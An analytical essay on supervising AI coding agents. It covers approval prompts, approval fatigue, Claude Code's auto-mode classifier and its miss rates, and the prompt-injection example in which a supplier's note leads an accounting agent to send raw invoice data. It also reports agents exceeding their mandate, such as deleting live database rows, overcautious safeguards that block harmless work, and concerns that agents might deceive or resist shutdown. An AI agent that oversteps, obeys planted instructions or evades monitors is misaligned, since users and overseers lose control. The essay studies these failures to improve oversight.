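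Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that a call to a file-editing tool contains the edit, but a shell command can run code that isn't in the command. Their example is `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" does, so the same command deletes only temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

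Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. An AI reviewer that read the whole conversation reduced the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm from 71.6% to 17.6%, but it also blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the researchers' system, Caper, ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed the reviewer what had changed, harm fell to 7.8% and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the twins.

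The same AI model judged commands poorly but their effects well. A person who sees only the command also has trouble judging it. Named tools help if their names and inputs reveal what they do, but a function called "migrate database" can reveal as little as `make clean`. Running the command first to see its effects isn't always possible, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run.

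### Approving one action at a time

A reviewer who understands every command still has to keep reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. As evidence for the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refused 3% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action, compared with 39% of the plans it presented.

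Approving 97% of actions would be reasonable if 97% were harmless, so Anthropic also ran a controlled test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a prepared coding environment. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so combining human and automated review would have stopped 943.

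The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests they see too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that routine prompts use up. One way to conserve that attention is to ask for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox removed 84% of its approval prompts.

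But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Asking people less often might prevent fatigue and still leave them missing too many dangerous commands.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

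### How automatic review works

Anthropic calls the system auto mode. Anthropic's documentation describes the order in which it handles a proposed action:

1. The software applies any rules the user has set, which may allow the action, block it or require a prompt. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
2. It allows most actions that only read information, and most edits inside the project folder.
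3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier.

The classifier is a second language model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, and that a web page might contain instructions meant to manipulate the classifier.

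In the version described there, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
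| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

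When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

### How far to trust the comparison

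Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers differed from ordinary users. They had no code of their own to lose, and they were working in an unfamiliar project, where it is harder to tell which commands belong. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. These differences can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but a developer protecting a live database might do much better than 13.6%.

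The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real ones. It missed 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the 52 real cases, although these tests used different versions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate on real cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and recommends that people still check high-stakes changes themselves.

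The flagged sessions are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged one kind of session more readily, the percentages could differ even if harm was equally common in both kinds.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection. None of the attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked without it, so the test reveals little about what auto mode adds. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's equivalent, automatic review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

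Independent results for auto mode are less impressive. Wu and colleagues found that 14.8% of 682 coding tasks with a hidden risk ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval. With auto mode, 44.0% were completed safely, compared with 57.4% without approval. In their tasks with harmful tools, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode. However, they replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI, and the agent without approval ran in different software. They were also comparing auto mode with their own system.

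Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven, to the participant. These participants blocked only 53.9% of the seven, even though they saw 10 prompts instead of 18.

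The AI reviewer found every unrequested action, but nearly half of them still went ahead because it could only ask people for approval. Anthropic's figures suggest that if its classifier had passed its 937 blocked commands to the testers instead of refusing them, and the testers had behaved as they did, they would have stopped only 137. Some of the approvals in Yan's study may have been sensible, though. People most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome.

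A third group in the study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked only 39.6% of the seven kinds of overreach.

Scrutiny also seems to decline outside experiments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. The study did not measure the code's quality, so reviewers may have relaxed partly because the agents improved.

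Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without looking closely, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

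### Plans and single actions

The higher refusal rate for plans might suggest that people should approve plans instead of steps, as some systems already have them do. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of hundreds, and the plan describes the work in terms a person can compare with what they wanted.

But the refusal rates don't show that people are better at finding danger in plans, because plans and actions differ in more than size. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they are already thinking about how to do it. In Claude Code, they can refuse a plan and say what to change, so they may refuse one just because they want a different library. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way and usually concerns a routine command. To test whether people are better at finding danger in plans, researchers could plant the same dangerous step in plans and in single prompts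 and compare how often people notice it.

Approving a plan also doesn't hold the agent to it unless some mechanism enforces the plan. In Claude Code, approval ends the planning phase, and what the agent may do then depends on the permission mode the user has chosen. CaMeL, by contrast, holds the agent to its original plan.

The same applies to limits that a user sets in conversation. If a user tells Claude Code not to upload any code, the classifier treats that as a reason to block uploads. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and the software shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version omits the instruction, the classifier no longer applies the limit. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a rule instead.

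### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Reviewing each action also fails when the harm lies in the sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent whose user tells it to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Following instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice records into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the rule. A typed tool catalogue wouldn't prevent this, because the designer has allowed every function involved.

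They tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
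| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The statement of the combined effect might read "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", followed by the destination the agent requested. Reviewers who saw it approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those who saw a short description, but they took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from having more facts, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about one unsafe request in four. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the statement or the log.

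Software can track such chains more reliably. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file. It detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. When it could block actions as well as report them, the share of unsafe actions carried out by one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Simple on the surface

"Descend to the first floor" is easy to follow partly because it leaves out how the robot gets down. A supervisor who sees only those words can't tell whether the robot is walking carefully or about to fall. Klissarov and colleagues similarly point out that an abstraction in programming can give a broader view but also obscure important details.

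Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure how the agents made decisions or used data. The researchers also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a person may just be tired of being asked.

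Programmatic tool calling makes an agent harder to supervise because one review decision covers many calls. When Claude Code calls tools this way, the classifier checks the program once before it runs and doesn't check the individual calls inside it.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Similarly, all three groups in Yan's study said they had a high degree of control, including the group that let about 60% of the unrequested actions through. Asking supervisors whether they feel in control therefore can't replace planting errors and counting how many they catch.

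## Why users and companies loosen restrictions

A person who approves nearly everything an agent proposes has little reason to keep answering its prompts, and many Claude Code users have turned some of them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is almost as broad in practice because a one-line Python program can issue any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

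Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The 62% combines very different choices, since a developer who stops approving each run of a test program gives up much less oversight than one who turns off every prompt. The 25% is clearer, but it counts sessions rather than users, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have run on isolated machines, the only place where skipping permission checks is acceptable according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

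A sandbox would also reduce the number of prompts, but it needs maintenance, while turning the prompts off needs none. Anthropic explains that users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that anything needing network access or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Evidence from other companies is more anecdotal. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's customers. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, a member of the AI tools team had watched "permission fatigue" slow colleagues down. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving prompts so much that one of them began building a replacement, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Many developers keep the prompts, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that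 they often approve some kinds of action without looking closely, which has much the same effect as turning the prompts off.

### When a prompt is worth answering

Loosening a restriction can be a reasonable response to a prompt that does little good. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is dangerous, $r$ the chance that the reviewer notices, $D$ the damage it would do, and $c$ the cost of answering, including the time the agent spends waiting. Answering is worthwhile if

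$$p\,r\,D > c$$

Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and answering each approval prompt takes a dollar's worth of time. If a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions, the prompts are worth answering when the average dangerous action would do more than about $1,100 of damage. That threshold rises to about $7,400 if the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Inattention makes prompts less useful, which gives people a reason to remove them.

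Some users appear to make this calculation for each kind of work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches from automatic review to checking each tool call by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

The person who answers a permission prompt doesn't always bear the damage. If a developer removes a restriction to save a few seconds and the agent then leaks a customer database, the customers lose their privacy. Developers who consider only the effects on themselves will remove more restrictions than their customers would want, so employers and governments sometimes take the choice away from them.

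### Do fewer prompts mean more work?

Companies have their own reason to reduce prompts if agents then produce more. Anthropic reports that among team and enterprise customers that have adopted Claude Code, people using automatic review ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison.

The people who chose automatic review may already have been more productive. Suppose heavy users submit ten changes a week, everyone else submits five, and automatic review has no effect. If half of adopters but only a fifth of non-adopters are heavy users, adopters would average 7.5 changes a week, 25% more than the 6 that non-adopters would average.

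The number of pull requests could also understate the benefit of automatic review, if developers choose it for large jobs that run all night and produce only one. It is a crude measure of output too, since an agent can split the same work into more pull requests. Nor does it show how many the companies accepted or later had to repair.

Making automatic review the default for a randomly chosen half of customers and comparing the two halves would largely settle whether it raises output. The comparison would also have to separate people who previously answered approval prompts from people who had turned them off, because automatic review loosens restrictions on the first group's agents and tightens them on the second group's. Any gain in output from removing interruptions should therefore appear mainly in the first group.

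### Longer tasks and the price of an interruption

Approval prompts become more burdensome as agents take on longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

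If an agent asks for approval once for every 15 minutes of human work it replaces, a one-hour task requires four approvals and a 27-hour task requires 108. Someone willing to answer four requests might well turn off approval requests before reaching 108.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

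Ordinary work may also involve much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those in figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google. If Naam is right, the pressure to remove prompts will still grow as horizons lengthen, but more slowly than METR's figures imply.

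The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, while the delay from a prompt depends on the agent's speed and on whether anyone is watching. Suppose an agent works for five minutes between prompts. If a person at the screen answers in ten seconds, the agent works about 97% of the time. If the person is busy and takes five minutes to answer, it works half the time. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Here that would mean 45 minutes between prompts, and the agent would work 90% of the time even with the busy person.

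A single approval prompt can halt an agent that is running overnight. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had needed approval at 10:20 and waited for him to wake up, it would have lost nearly the whole night. He also runs three or four sessions at once. If each of four agents asked for approval every five minutes, he would get a prompt every 75 seconds on average.

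Automatic checks have a similar problem if each false alarm ends the session. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its test. If these errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run of $n$ actions finishes without one is

$$0.996^n$$

That is 82% for 50 actions but only 13% for 500. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting the agent continue after a block, so that a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

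An unnoticed mistake also does more harm in a longer task. An agent that misunderstands its instructions early in an overnight task can waste as much of the night as one that waits for approval, and it may also do damage. Users with long tasks therefore have more reason to want a check, as long as they don't have to be present for it.

### Whether competition turns tools into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted this pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Some people concerned about safety had proposed building only tools, which would answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. A system that waits for a person to act is slower and more expensive, so companies that let their systems act will outcompete those that don't. Agents will also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that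 can choose its own actions can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

The behaviour of Claude Code's users supports the economic half of the argument. So does the finding that agents do much better on office tasks with a shell than with a fixed list of tools. Training can also gradually weaken a restriction without any competition, as when options shrink to single steps.

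An agent doesn't need much power over the outside world to choose what to read or compute. It can run thousands of experiments in a sandbox without being able to send an email or delete a live database. Gwern's argument that agents are more intelligent is therefore a weaker case against limiting their effects on the outside world. The economic case also has to include the cost of accidents. Engineers at Nuro wanted fewer permission prompts, but the company thought skipping permissions altogether was too dangerous for security and legal reasons.

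Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies could instead get the full range of useful abilities from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might design a part, another test the design, and others develop new services. The collection could do what people want from a general agent without any single system pursuing broad, long-term goals of its own.

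Anthropic sells something close to such a service. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for weaknesses, would use a model that few customers could access directly. Claude Security's customers get the model's findings but can't give it arbitrary instructions.

Dividing work into services is harder when nobody knows in advance which ones a task will need. An accounting agent may open an invoice, find that it refers to a contract, and then need to search the company's email. If people have to arrange every handoff, they become the bottleneck again. If another AI system arranges them over several days, that system starts to resemble the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Drexler could reply that the coordinator can have a limited task and budget too, but CaMeL's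 lower scores on AgentDojo suggest that agents may complete fewer tasks when the plan is fixed in advance.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building AI systems with no goals. They worry that a sufficiently capable agent might deceive people or resist being switched off in pursuit of its goals, and they argue that a system designed only to explain and predict would be safer. One part of their proposed "Scientist AI" forms theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts include uncertainty estimates in their output.

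Gwern's argument gives a company a reason to turn Bengio and colleagues' system into an agent. A short program could do this by repeatedly querying the system for the action that would best achieve some goal and then carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues make the good point that their system would still be useful as a guardrail in a world with agents. It could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Claude Code's classifier does a similar job today, but it is an ordinary language model without the properties that Bengio and colleagues want.

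Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. The systems they describe range from models that only process text to agents that can write and run new code without human constraints. They oppose developing fully autonomous agents and recommend ones that remain partly under human control.

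On a strict reading, their limit still allows a lot. It allows a coding agent to write and run programs all night inside a sandbox, because the agent is working under constraints that people have set. But the same agent comes close to what they oppose if a user turns off its sandbox and prompts, which takes only one setting.

People supervise agents poorly, which is the hardest evidence for Mitchell and colleagues to answer. If reviewers miss most dangerous commands, keeping a person involved may add delay without adding much safety. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that human control also includes deciding which tools and data the agent gets, and that poor reviewing is a reason to give the agent less access rather than to remove the reviewer. This reply is strongest for irreversible actions and weaker when an agent is editing files that a developer can easily restore.

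### One model with two sets of safeguards

Users can turn off a coding agent's permission prompts, but they can't turn off limits that a developer enforces on its own servers. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show how such limits reduce capability, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers flag requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and the system passes many of them to a less capable model. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to organisations and individuals it has vetted. These safeguards limit what a user can get from the model, while a tool list limits what an agent can do with a computer, but both act from outside the model.

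In its defence, Anthropic says the safeguards make a wider release possible. In April 2026, it gave an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations. It released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

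That average doesn't show how often the safeguards affect someone who works in a restricted field. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics to another model. If 4% of all sessions trigger the safeguards, a security analyst may run into them every day, even though most users may never notice them.

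Anthropic published scores for both forms of version 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a critical post by a pseudonymous software blogger. Anthropic attributed the difference to tasks on which earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. Because the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, paddo concludes that the safeguards gave users worse results on work that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

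The 5.1-point gap equals about three and a half of the 66 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}$, or about 2.8 points, so the gap is suggestive but could be partly chance. Anthropic's explanation makes a real effect more likely, because the company could see where the safeguards had intervened. But it also implies that the safeguards may lower the score less now than they did then.

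The published gap is smaller for version 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research. Because the benchmarks differ, comparing the two gaps doesn't show how much the safeguards improved between versions. But the 5.2 scores suggest that the safeguards now reduce performance very little on at least some demanding work outside the restricted fields.

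Neither comparison measures the loss of capability in those fields. Anthropic lists cybersecurity and protein design scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. A company can't use the general scores to estimate its own loss unless it knows what share of its work the safeguards affect.

In *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, written after a few weeks of using the model, software engineer Osmani treats the friction as an early problem that Anthropic could solve, and as less important than the model's capability. This puts him between the critics and the company.

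### When the fallback is the weak point

The safeguards can also make the system less safe in one respect, because a weaker model answers the requests they flag. paddo cites an attack test in which 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from the fallback's responses, and none came from Fable's own 2,826 answers. In a separate test of computer use, 21 of 29 successful attacks involved a fallback.

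This doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted the same attacks. The fallback may have received the harder cases, since the classifiers send it suspicious-looking requests. But Anthropic also found Fable 5.1 slightly less aligned (less likely to behave as its developers intend) than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

Because the fallback model is less capable, it may be less help to an attacker with a dangerous cybersecurity task. But it is also easier to trick, so switching to it is a disadvantage for a company worried about prompt injection. The safeguards can therefore reduce the risk of deliberate misuse while increasing the risk that someone else takes over the user's agent.

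### Limits removed, replaced and kept

Anthropic removed one of these limits in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says all users may have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Defenders need this to repair their software, although attackers can use the same findings. Requests to exploit a vulnerability, test a network's defences or examine compiled programs still go to a weaker model. Anthropic says it kept a wide safety margin because the model had become better at cybersecurity, so the classifiers will still block some harmless uses.

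Anthropic replaced a broad limit on biology with a narrower one. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or textbook biology.

A classifier may flag far fewer requests because it is better targeted or because it is less strict. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous. An 85% cut leaves 150. If those include all 100 dangerous requests, the new classifier is much more precise and just as protective. If they include only 15, it is only less strict, and 85 more dangerous requests get through. To show which happened, Anthropic would have to publish how many dangerous requests the classifier caught before and after the change.

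Automatic review in Claude Code replaces approval prompts. Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for the extra text the review classifier processes. But the new default doesn't apply to people who had already set their own, so someone who had permanently turned off all checks would get no protection from it.

Anthropic kept some limits even in automatic mode. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service, whatever the user says. Users who want to do this have to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. At first, Anthropic left the mode optional for enterprise customers, to give their administrators time to review the change.

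Customers add limits of their own. As Kunsman put it, "you're still responsible for what happens." Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and Zhou himself reviews each comment Claude Code makes on a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare technology company Garner Health set automatic mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Gusto sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a system that checks each call. These customers' decision to keep some restrictions is more telling because they want speed and Vorwerck wrote about them to promote automatic review.

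Governments can impose limits that neither the developer nor its customers would have chosen. In June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable after the United States applied export controls in response to a technique for getting round the models' safeguards. At that point, the alternative to a stricter safeguard was no access. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

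Some laws require human involvement in decisions even if an agent would be faster and more accurate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, generally gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. A bank that lets an agent reject loan applications may therefore have to keep a human decision-maker. European regulators' guidance says that this involvement must be meaningful, so an employee who approves every rejection without reading it wouldn't satisfy the rule.
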